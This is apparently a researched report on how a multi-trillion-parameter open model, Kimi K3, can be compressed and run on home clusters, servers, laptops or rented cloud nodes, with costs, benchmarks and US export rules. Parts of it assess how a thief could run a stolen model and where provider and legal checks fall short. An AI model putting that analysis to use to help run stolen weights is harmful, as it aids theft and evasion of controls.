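Pruning removes some weights altogether. In a mixture-of-experts model, the obvious weights to remove are whole experts that the router rarely uses. On qtum's sample text, the router in layer 40 of Kimi K3 picked the least-used expert 52 times and the most-used one 57,948 times.

The main method, REAP, comes from *REAP the Experts* (2025), and *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes how it works. REAP runs sample text through the model and, for each token that reaches an expert, multiplies the size of the expert's output by the weight the router gave that expert. The average of these products is the expert's score. REAP then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router chooses from the rest. The alternative is to merge similar experts, but *REAP the Experts* argues that the router can then no longer control them independently, which causes an error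 that can't be removed. Pruning saves memory but doesn't reduce the amount of data read per token, because the router still picks 16 experts each time.

qtum wanted a version of Kimi K3 that would fit in 512 GiB, and found that quantization alone could not get there without wrecking the model. Deleting 64 of the 896 experts in each layer, using a simpler score than REAP's, cut a 1-bit version from 539.7 to 503.3 GiB. Its perplexity went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change well within the measurement error.

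That is encouraging, but the test used only about 6,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. The exact copy of Kimi K3 scored 1.35 on the same text, so the 1-bit version was already much worse before qtum removed anything. Pruning removes the abilities that the deleted experts provided, and the sample text determines which experts are deleted. If the sample contains no Swahili, the program is likely to delete the experts that handle it, and a test on English text won't reveal the loss. qtum put extra Chinese into the sample for this reason.

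vcruz305 cut further in *Kimi-K3-Neuron-IQ2-GGUF*, removing individual neurons inside the experts and storing the rest at an average of under 2 bits per weight. This reduced the model to 354 GiB, less than a quarter of its published size.

### How compressed models do at real work

The best evidence on reasoning and coding comes from smaller models, because they are cheap enough to test properly. Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* tested a model with 27 billion parameters, using about $3,000 of rented GPU time. The 4-bit version, at 17 gigabytes instead of 55, matched the original on graduate-level science questions, following instructions and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 2-bit version still followed instructions well but scored noticeably lower on Terminal-Bench, where it also wrote about a quarter more tokens on the tasks both versions solved. The 1-bit versions did about as well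 as random guessing on the science questions. They did worse when given more time to reason, because they more often reached their token limit and returned an empty answer.

Compressing this model to 4 bits seems to do it almost no harm, even without quantization-aware training. There are some warning signs for agents, which are models that work through tasks by calling tools and reacting to the results. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Final scores did not change significantly for any of them, and 8 bits did almost no damage. But when Google's Gemma-4-31B handled telephone-company problems, the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. Its score stayed flat because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation. When Jang and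 colleagues counted only the conversations with at most two failures, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, were barely affected.

Earlier work also found that the damage depends on the task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites tests by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization reduced performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a 4-bit agent can reach the same final accuracy while using its tools differently and failing in different ways.

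Below 4 bits, results depend heavily on the method. In September 2026, *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still described 4 bits as the limit for compressing a finished model. Two months later, *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) went well below it. Kim used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as Migdał and tested it on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes each on average. An earlier 3-bit version of the model had scored 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks.

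Kim's main change was to the calibration. Many methods calibrate on short pieces of web text, which don't resemble an agent's work. Kim used recordings of the original model working as an agent, and counted errors only on the tokens the model had written, leaving out the long tool outputs.

| Average bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44 | 62.6% | 97.7% |
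| 3.0 | 47 | 63.8% | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 46 | 60.2% | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 33 | 52.4% | 86.0% |

The 3-bit and 2.5-bit versions matched the original within the noise of the tests. The 2-bit version lost a quarter of the DeepSWE tasks. Kim tested only one model and ran each DeepSWE task once, so small differences mean little, but the drop at 2 bits is too large to be chance. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) also found a sharp drop at 2 bits in three other models, tested on using tools in Polish.

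A heavily compressed large model can still be better than a small one at full precision. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, solved 54% of DeepSWE tasks in its tests, while the uncompressed 27-billion-parameter model solved about 40%. However, Unsloth warns against using 1-bit versions as agents, based on results from the smaller model. The "1-bit" version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averages over 3 bits per weight, because the model contains large lookup tables that Unsloth keeps at 4 bits or more. Unsloth's smallest version of Kimi K3 averages 1.7 bits per weight. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the 1-bit file takes up 75 gigabytes, compared with 355 at 16 bits.

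There don't seem to be any published scores for Kimi K3 on long agent tasks at 3 bits or below. WASTE's announcement and main page give no benchmark scores for its 3-bit format. Unsloth demonstrated the 1-bit version by having it program an animation of an aquarium bursting, next to attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Cost is probably the main reason for the lack of published scores, since Migdał's tests cost about $3,000 for a model with a hundredth as many parameters.

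Results from the small models may not carry over to Kimi K3. Moonshot AI has already rounded its weights to 4 bits, whereas Kim and Migdał started from 16, so Kim's method might do worse on it. If the method worked equally well, Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits per weight would take up about 875 gigabytes and fit in one server of eight H200 chips instead of two servers.

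## How fast do the largest open models run on home hardware?

Even at 2.5 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs more memory than any single consumer computer has. Since Moonshot AI published the weights in late July 2026, hobbyists have worked around this by linking several desktop machines, filling a server with ordinary memory, or leaving most of the model on disk. The fastest of these set-ups produces about 20 tokens per second, and the slowest one token every six seconds.

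### Linking desktop machines

Software can split a model's layers between machines, so that one machine holds the first half and another holds the rest. For each token, the first machine runs its layers and sends on the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Kimi K3's hidden state has 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, so almost any cable is fast enough. But with a single user only one machine works at a time, so extra machines add memory without adding speed. A post on Nvidia's developer forum reports 5.2 tokens per second this way for Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on two DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each.

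Tensor parallelism instead cuts every table of weights into slices and gives each machine one slice. All the machines work on the same layer at once, each reading only its own slice. As in a datacenter, they have to stop and combine partial results more than once per layer, or around 200 times per token for Kimi K3. Each exchange carries little data, so the delay in starting it matters much more than the capacity of the cable.

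Apple's Mac Studio desktops show how large that delay can be. Apple says that since macOS 26.2, Macs joined by Thunderbolt 5 cables can use RDMA (remote direct memory access), which moves data straight from one machine's memory to another's. Older connections passed everything through the network controller and the processor. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, ran at 5 tokens per second over the older kind of connection and 25 with RDMA. The time per token therefore fell from 200 milliseconds to 40 on the same chips with the same weights.

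Adding machines still brings limited gains in speed. Geerling tested up to four linked Macs in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that in these tests DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, ran at 21.1 tokens per second on one machine, 27.8 on two and 32.5 on four. Four Macs were thus about 50% faster than one. Kimi K2 Thinking, which does not fit on one Mac, ran at 21.6 tokens per second on two and 28.3 on four.

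### Kimi K3 on Macs

Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, ran Kimi K3 on four Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, using six cables to connect every machine directly to the others. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* reports speeds of 238 tokens per second for reading the prompt (prefill) and 14.7 for generating text (decode). The Macs cost about $16,000 each, or about $64,000 in total, and Apple has since discontinued them.

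The version Ziskind ran kept all 896 experts in each layer, and quantization alone shrank it to 817 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per weight. MindStudio mistakenly calls the original 1.56-terabyte download "8-bit", but Moonshot AI stores the experts at 4 bits. The four Macs therefore ran a more heavily quantized copy than the one Moonshot AI published, which could reduce the quality of its output.

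Ziskind also had the cluster build a web application from a detailed prompt. It took about four hours, while a cloud service running GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 finished the same job in about 15 minutes.

Two Macs are enough if the owner compresses the model a little. A developer who goes by avlp12 published a 948-gigabyte version for a pair of them, avlp12's *Kimi-K3-Alis-MLX-Dynamic-2.71bpw*, and then replaced it with one of about 2.1 bits per weight. The change log that avlp12 (2026) kept shows how much of the speed depends on software:

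- Decode began at 2.5 tokens per second.
- New code for reading the compressed experts raised it to 4.5.
- A series of smaller changes, including RDMA, brought it to 7.0.
- Splitting more of each layer between the two machines brought it to 8.8.
- Speculative decoding gave 10.0 to 10.6 on code.

The hardware was the same throughout. Prefill stayed slow, at about 25 seconds for a 2,000-token prompt.

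### Sixteen DGX Sparks

The only home cluster with a published run of Kimi K3 at its original precision belongs to ciprianveg, a member of Nvidia's developer forum. In *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, ciprianveg described combining eight DGX Sparks with a brother's eight, for about two terabytes of memory. The cluster draws a little over 2,000 watts, and another member calculated that two ordinary American household circuits could power it.

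The first speeds, above 21 tokens per second, were wrong because the model was stuck repeating itself, and a draft model can predict repeated text very easily. After ciprianveg fixed the loops, the cluster ran at about 15 tokens per second in real coding work with a short context. With 64,000 tokens already in the context, it took 78 seconds to produce the first token and then ran at 8.8 tokens per second.

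ciprianveg's verdict after a day of use was that the cluster was "not usable at agentic coding, at least not yet". A coding agent's context fills up with code and test output, so the speed at 64,000 tokens counts for more than the speed at the start. Not everyone on the forum agreed that speed was the problem. One member argued that Kimi K3 can work unsupervised for hours, and that the length of context and the quality of the answers matter more.

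The sixteen Sparks ran Kimi K3 at 15 tokens per second, less than half the speed their memory would allow. Each Spark reads 273 gigabytes per second, so sixteen read about 4,400. At its published precision, Kimi K3 needs about 136 gigabytes per token, which would allow 32 passes through the model per second, and with a draft model each pass can yield several tokens. Most of the time must therefore have gone to communication between machines and to software that was not yet tuned for them.

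The network matters more during prefill, when the machines exchange results for thousands of tokens at once. The hidden states for a batch of 2,048 tokens take up about 29 megabytes, compared with 14 kilobytes for a single token. The switch connecting ciprianveg's machines limited each link to 100 gigabits per second. A bigger switch costs around $10,000 and, according to ciprianveg, is too loud to keep at home.

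The drop in speed at long context also looks like a software problem. The developers of the laptop program *WARP* put Kimi K3's KV cache at 0.21 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens, which scales to about 3 gigabytes at 64,000 tokens. That adds very little to the 136 gigabytes of weights to be read. The open-weight model GLM does not slow down this way on the same kind of machines, ciprianveg noted.

Later results support this reading. With a newer draft model and other software changes, ciprianveg measured 21 tokens per second at short context, 13.0 at 60,000 tokens and 11.3 at 120,000, and now judged that the cluster had "started to be usable". The new 21 comes from a speed test and the old 15 from real coding, so the fairer comparison is at long context, where speed rose from 8.8 to 13.0. Prefill did not improve. The first token took 82 seconds to arrive at 60,000 tokens and 170 seconds at 120,000.

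### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

A single server can also run Kimi K3, with the experts in ordinary memory and the shared parts on a graphics card. When the router picks an expert that is not on the card, the software can copy the expert's weights to the card over PCIe, the link between the card and the rest of the computer. Or it can send the token's data to the server's processor (the CPU), which does the arithmetic and sends back the result.

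In Kimi K3, one expert takes up about 17 megabytes at 4 bits, while the input it needs for one token is about 7 kilobytes. Copying all the experts for one token to the GPU, some 26 gigabytes, over a 32-gigabyte-per-second PCIe link would take 0.8 seconds, which caps the speed at a little over one token per second. Running the experts on the CPU avoids this copying, but the limits are then the speed of the server's memory and the CPU's slow arithmetic.

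Lv, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured both bottlenecks on a 35-billion-parameter model in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment*. Copying the missing experts to the graphics card took 3.80 milliseconds per layer, while running them on the card took 0.73 milliseconds. In another test, the CPU ran the missing experts, taking 3.28 milliseconds per layer, while the card finished its own share in 0.46 milliseconds and then waited.

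Their system, Apex, copies the busiest experts to the card and leaves the others to the CPU, because copying an expert takes the same time however many tokens need it, whereas the CPU's work grows with each token. When Lv and colleagues copied the four busiest experts, the CPU took 2.52 milliseconds and the card 2.66, so the layer took 2.66 milliseconds instead of 3.28. The full system also predicts the next layer's experts so that it can start copying them early. It beat the best existing method by up to 51.9% in prefill and 39.5% in decode. The split depends on some experts being busier than others, but when one person is generating text, each chosen expert has exactly one token to process. Someone running a stolen model alone would probably gain less.

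The best-known server run of Kimi K3 comes from an unnamed hobbyist, whose machine had 768 gigabytes of DDR5 memory and two 32-gigabyte Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, according to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*. It ran a 2-bit version of the model (Q2_K), processing the prompt (prefill) at 50 to 70 tokens per second and generating text at about 4. The standard benchmark program crashed, and the speed rose during the run.

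Part of the model was probably still on the disk. DevQuasar's *moonshotai.Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a version in the same format, averages 2.9 bits per weight and takes up about a terabyte, over 100 gigabytes more than the machine's memory and graphics cards can hold combined. If a tenth of the expert reads came from disk, the machine would read about 2 gigabytes from disk per token, and a disk reading 10 gigabytes per second would limit it to 5 tokens per second, which fits the measured 4. Disk reads would also explain why the speed rose, as often-used experts moved into memory. Another hobbyist, with less memory (512 gigabytes) and two RTX 6000 cards, averaged 0.23 tokens per second, according to Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*. That run used an unfinished software patch, so the smaller memory may not account for the whole gap.

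The price of such a server is hard to estimate because memory prices have risen so much. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, one user proposed a second-hand server with 1.5 terabytes of older DDR4 memory for $6,230 to $9,150, and expected it to run at 3 to 6 tokens per second, but had not built it. Others replied that the prices were fantasy. One put new DDR5 at $1,000 or more for 32 gigabytes, or about $50,000 for 1.5 terabytes. Another found used 128-gigabyte modules for $1,800 to $2,000, or roughly $22,000 to $24,000 for the same amount. At those rates, the 768 gigabytes in the 4-token server would cost between $12,000 and $24,000, before the cards and other parts.

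A smaller model has run on cheaper memory. *Discontinued Optane Local LLM Powers a Kimi K2.5 Desktop Run* describes a Reddit user's desktop that ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens per second. The desktop had a 12-gigabyte graphics card and 768 gigabytes of Optane, a slower kind of memory that Intel no longer makes.

### Streaming experts from disk

On a 64-gigabyte MacBook Pro, WARP keeps about 27 gigabytes of shared weights in memory and all of Kimi K3's experts on the internal disk. At 3 bits per weight, the experts for one token come to about 17 gigabytes, and the disk reads 12.78 gigabytes per second:

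17 GB ÷ 12.78 GB/s ≈ 1.3 seconds per token

Reading from disk alone would therefore limit the laptop to about 0.75 tokens per second. The first version, which Bambini announced in July, ran at 0.32, or about three seconds per token. According to figures in a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, 53.5% of that time went on reading experts, 20% on the experts' arithmetic and 14.5% on the Kimi Delta Attention layers. Eliminating the reading time would have raised the speed only to about 0.7 tokens per second. Bambini had originally projected 1 to 1.5, and later attributed the shortfall to underestimating the size of the shared weights and the time spent on arithmetic.

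Prefill ran at 0.47 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token prompt would take about 35 minutes. Prefill is a little faster than decode because the program processes prompt tokens in batches of up to 64 and reads each expert it needs once per batch. The disk has to be fast and internal. Bambini's external drive reached only 0.94 gigabytes per second over USB, so reading 17 gigabytes from it would take 18 seconds.

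WARP has since become faster. In July it took 49 seconds to give a 16-token answer that the capital of Italy is Rome. The current version takes 27 seconds, and its developers report speeds of 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second. It now reads from the disk while the processor is calculating, which shortens the total wait.

A single DGX Spark did worse, although it has twice the laptop's memory. OakMind AI's *Kimi K3 NVFP4* reports 0.16 tokens per second with the experts at 4 bits, and 395 seconds before the first token. Even for a short prompt, the software reads every expert in the model once, about 1.5 terabytes, so it read just under 4 gigabytes per second during that wait. The decode speed implies a similar rate. The disk, or the way the software reads it, seems to limit the machine's speed. Someone who reviewed WASTE's code with an AI model had projected 0.8 to 1.2 tokens per second for a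 Spark, assuming its disk would deliver 12 to 15 gigabytes per second.

Smaller models stream faster. In March, Willison (2026) relayed reports of Kimi K2.5 running at about 1.7 tokens per second on a 128-gigabyte Mac with an M4 Max chip, and of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model running at 0.6 tokens per second on an iPhone.

### Guessing which experts come next

An expert already in memory doesn't have to be read from disk, so these programs use spare memory as a cache. But Kimi K3 goes through 17 gigabytes of experts for each token before returning to the first layer, so a smaller cache has usually discarded an expert before it is needed again. Bambini found almost no reuse with caches below that size.

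A larger cache can even slow the model down. When WARP's developers enlarged the cache from 17 to 23 gigabytes on the 64-gigabyte laptop, the share of experts found in it rose from 36% to 38%, but speed fell from 0.63 tokens per second to less than 0.1. The operating system had run short of memory, so experts counted as cached often had to be read from disk.

A program can get more out of the same disk by predicting which experts it will need. Each layer makes only a modest change to the hidden state, so the program can apply the next layer's router early and start reading the experts it picks. The real router still decides, so a wrong guess wastes a read but doesn't alter the answer. In *In-Depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-Fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading*, Lin, He and Chen (2025) tried this on Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that uses two of its eight experts per layer, and 84.6%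 of the guesses were right. They counted guesses on one short prompt and did not load any experts early, so they did not measure the effect on speed. They did test a cache that kept the most frequently used experts rather than the most recently used. It raised the speed from 2.34 to 4.32 tokens per second on one graphics card, but only from 3.07 to 3.09 on another. The share of needed experts found in the cache rose by less than two percentage points, so the large gain on the first card probably has some other cause.

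Using fewer experts per token also increases speed. WARP goes from 0.59 to 0.89 tokens per second when it uses 8 experts per token instead of 16, but it loses some accuracy, and its developers keep the default at 16.

Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) take this idea furthest in *KEEP*. They found that the half of the experts most important to a given prompt make 96% to 99% of the total expert contribution, but that this half differs from prompt to prompt, which is why permanently deleting experts does so much damage. KEEP reads the prompt with the full model and counts how often the router picks each expert. A small formula, fitted in advance on sample prompts, uses those counts to predict which experts the answer will need. The counts alone are not enough because the top quarter of experts while reading the prompt (prefill) and the top quarter while writing the answer (decode) overlap by less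 than 60%. KEEP then loads the chosen experts into the graphics card and main memory, blocks the rest, and writes the whole answer without using the disk.

In tests on three models of 35 to 749 billion parameters, KEEP kept at least 99% of the original accuracy with half the experts blocked, and 90% to 97% with three quarters blocked. Permanently deleting three quarters with REAP lowered accuracy by 26 to 40 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score did not drop with half the experts blocked, dropped about two points with 65% blocked, and fell from 79.8 to 71.2 with three quarters blocked. On a desktop with one RTX 5090, the model generated text two to three times as fast with KEEP as with the popular program llama.cpp.

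Kleinegger and Alistarh did not test Kimi K3. If their method worked as well on that model, a quarter of the experts at 3 bits would take about 255 gigabytes, which a well-equipped workstation could hold. Prefill would still have to read all the experts, about a terabyte, from disk, which would take at least 80 seconds at the MacBook's disk speed.

### The Kimi K3 runs side by side

All the speeds in this table come from hobbyists or the software's developers, and nobody seems to have repeated them independently. The figures for Ziskind's run and the two server runs are also second-hand, from MindStudio, which sells AI software, and Daily News, which summarises other people's posts. "Short" means a context of a few thousand tokens at most.

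| Hardware | Price | Bits per weight | Context | Prefill, tokens/s | Decode, tokens/s | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 DGX Sparks, first version | not given | 4 | short | not given | 15 | ciprianveg |
| | | | 64,000 | 761 | 8.8 | |
| 16 DGX Sparks, later version | not given | 4 | short | 611 | 21 | ciprianveg |
| | | | 60,000 | 684 | 13.0 | |
| | | | 120,000 | 650 | 11.3 | |
| 4 Mac Studios, 512 GB each | about $64,000 | 2.3 | not given | 238 | 14.7 | Ziskind, through MindStudio |
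| 2 Macs | not given | 2.1 | not given | about 80 | 8.8 | avlp12 |
| Server, 768 GB and two RTX 5090 | memory alone $12,000–24,000 (estimate) | about 2.9 | not given | 50–70 | 4 | a hobbyist, through Daily News |
| Workstation, 512 GB and two RTX 6000 | not given | not given | not given | not given | 0.23 | a hobbyist, through Daily News |
| 64 GB MacBook Pro, July | not given | 3 | short | 0.47 | 0.32–0.34 | Bambini |
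| 64 GB MacBook Pro, current | not given | 3 | short | not given | 0.45–0.62 | *WARP* |
| 1 DGX Spark | not given | 4 | short | 395 s to first token | 0.16 | OakMind AI |

The four Macs and the first version of the Spark cluster wrote at almost the same speed, although the Macs had fewer bytes to read per token because Ziskind's version of the model was more compressed. The Sparks read prompts about three times as fast, a difference EXO Labs exploited when it paired one machine of each kind. A coding agent reads far more text than it writes, so the Sparks' faster prefill may matter more than a few extra tokens per second of output.

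## Can the hardware be rented or obtained illegally?

The fastest home set-up for Kimi K3 generates about 20 tokens per second, while a server with eight recent datacenter chips generates more than 100. These servers cost several hundred thousand dollars each, but many companies rent them out by the hour.

### What a node costs

Cloud companies usually quote a price per GPU-hour, so an eight-GPU node costs eight times the quoted figure per hour. The largest companies charge the most. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) gives September prices of $55.04 an hour at Amazon and $88.49 at Google for a node of eight Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Specialist companies and marketplaces, where many owners list their machines, are often much cheaper.

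For newer chips, gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour* (2026) lists B300s at $5.65 per GPU-hour from DigitalOcean with a one-year commitment, and B200s from $3.50 at Vultr with no commitment. Narahari's *NVIDIA H200 GPU Guide 2026* (2026) lists the H200 at $3.85 on the Akash marketplace in October. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) gives hourly prices for a whole H200 node of $50.44 at CoreWeave, a large AI cloud, and $47.76 at Amazon for capacity booked in advance. The table multiplies these rates out, counting a month as 30 days.

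| Eight-GPU node | Per hour | One node, day | One node, month | One node, year | Three nodes, day | Three nodes, month | Three nodes, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, DigitalOcean | $45.20 | $1,085 | $32,500 | $396,000 | $3,250 | $97,600 | $1.19 million |
| B200, Vultr | $28.00 | $672 | $20,200 | $245,000 | $2,020 | $60,500 | $736,000 |
| H200, Akash | $30.80 | $739 | $22,200 | $270,000 | $2,220 | $66,500 | $809,000 |
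| H200, Amazon | $47.76 | $1,146 | $34,400 | $418,000 | $3,440 | $103,000 | $1.26 million |
| H200, CoreWeave | $50.44 | $1,211 | $36,300 | $442,000 | $3,630 | $109,000 | $1.33 million |

Renting a more expensive node can cost less overall if the model needs fewer of them. At the lowest prices above, Kimi K3 fits on one B300 node for $1,085 a day, but needs two B200 nodes for $1,344 in total or two H200 nodes for $1,478. Three B300 nodes, at about $3,250 a day, would hold a model at the top of Li's range for Claude Fable 5.

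Older chips work too. On 28 July, the day after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, the British cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on four of its own H100 nodes. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives the price as $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day. That is a spot price, a discounted rate for spare machines that the provider can take back at any time. Four H100 nodes would cost about $5,300 a day at Amazon's normal price and about $8,500 at Google's. Downloading the model took about 32 minutes, and it was ready 11 minutes after the software started. It held a conversation, used tools and read an image. The nodes communicated over ordinary Ethernet, without the special networking of a training cluster.

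Buying a server might be cheaper than renting one for someone who wants it for more than a year or two. IntuitionLabs (2026) puts an eight-GPU H200 server at $320,000 to $420,000 and a B200 server at $400,000 to $500,000. At Akash's rate, the rent on an H200 server would equal the purchase price after 14 to 19 months, not counting the buyer's electricity and cooling costs.

### Whether there is one to rent

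The median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 per GPU-hour in the roughly two years to November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracked 75 providers. That group mixes B200s and B300s with a gaming card, the RTX 5090, and the listings change from month to month, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a B300 costs to rent. The median for the group that includes the H100 and H200 rose much less, from $1.35 to $1.60.

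GPU supply was tight in the spring. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI companies find capacity, compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had more than doubled since September 2025, and that some still charged little more for a B200 than for an H200.

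A shortage affects a company looking for thousands of chips much more than a person looking for eight or sixteen. Small orders can also go through marketplaces such as Vast.ai, one of the larger ones, which offers ready-made set-ups for Kimi K3. But prices and stock change weekly, and a customer may have to wait for a whole node or accept a spot machine that becomes unavailable partway through a job.

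### What providers and governments check

Hyperstack tells new customers to create an account and set up billing. Cloud companies' terms generally forbid illegal use, and a company that learns of stolen files on its machines can close the account and give its records to the police. But a provider that rents out whole virtual machines does not normally inspect the files its customers load. From outside, running a stolen model looks much like running Kimi K3, because both are large jobs that keep the GPUs busy.

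In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2024) describes it as aimed at foreign hackers who abuse American cloud services and at the training of large AI models. The rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later.

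Since then, the US government has concentrated on keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, mainly through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods abroad. These controls are hard to apply to rented computing, because the chip stays where it is and the customer logs in from somewhere else. Senator McCormick's office (2025), announcing a bill to change this, complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had no authority to require a licence for remote access. The House of Representatives passed its version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines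 cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026).

The Bureau did not wait for it. Its new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is roughly its effect, but the legal mechanism is different. The rule still controls the movement of chips, and adds a condition about who will use them:

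- A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
- If a data center starts serving such companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.
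- Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
- Sellers and data centers must look into who owns their customers.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever will use them, because the Bureau considers smuggling through those countries likely. American-owned companies are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

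Nvidia has warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. The rule is interim, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

"Significant" has a precise meaning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance at one data center, or across several that work as one. A chip's points are roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

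990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 points per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 nodes

A B300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 60,000 points, so the threshold is 200 chips, or 25 nodes. One node is 4% of the threshold, and three are 12%. The threshold suits the rule's purpose, which is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips. The rule was not designed to stop anyone from running a single finished model. It applies according to where a company has its headquarters, so it does not cover an American or European thief who rents a node.

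The same rule also removed the export-control category for the weights of advanced AI models. The Biden administration created that category in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced and has now formally repealed. Stealing a model is still a crime, but the US can no longer use this category to prosecute someone who sends one abroad.

### Smuggled chips

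American prosecutors have brought a series of cases over Nvidia chips bound for China. In the largest case with guilty pleas that the U.S. Department of Justice has described, a Texas man and his company, Hao Global, admitted in October 2025 to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At IntuitionLabs' price of $30,000 to $55,000 for an H200, that would be 2,900 to 5,300 chips, or about 360 to 670 nodes, while Kimi K3 needs two H200 nodes.

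Other cases are smaller or have not reached a verdict. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that prosecutors charged the four in November 2025 with sending Nvidia GPUs to China. The alleged scheme used a fake property company in Florida and a route through Thailand, according to Fortune (2026). Thailand also appears in a March 2026 case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). In November, House Democrats asked for records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

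Court cases cover only the shipments that investigators find, and estimates of the total are far larger. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

Many restricted chips may have reached Chinese companies without leaving the countries they were sold to. The licence requirement has covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023, but the Trump administration's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left their position unclear for about a year. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, an industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have gone to Chinese-linked companies abroad in that time. On 31 May 2026,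 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that sales to these subsidiaries need a licence, but it did not require data centers that already had the chips to switch them off.

A US rule from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, also allows H200 exports to China, up to half the volume that American customers receive. Chinese buyers must check their own customers' identities to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

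Smuggling is the illegal source of computing best suited to a very large model. Smugglers deal in H100s and H200s, which have run Kimi K3. The datacenter versions of these chips need a matching board with fast connections between them, so loose chips alone don't make a server, but some of the smuggling cases involve complete servers.

### Stolen accounts and hijacked servers

Criminals also use other people's computing remotely. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used a customer's stolen cloud login to access language models hosted by the cloud company. Sysdig estimated that this could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. That December, Microsoft sued a group for using customers' stolen keys to create harmful images on its AI service.

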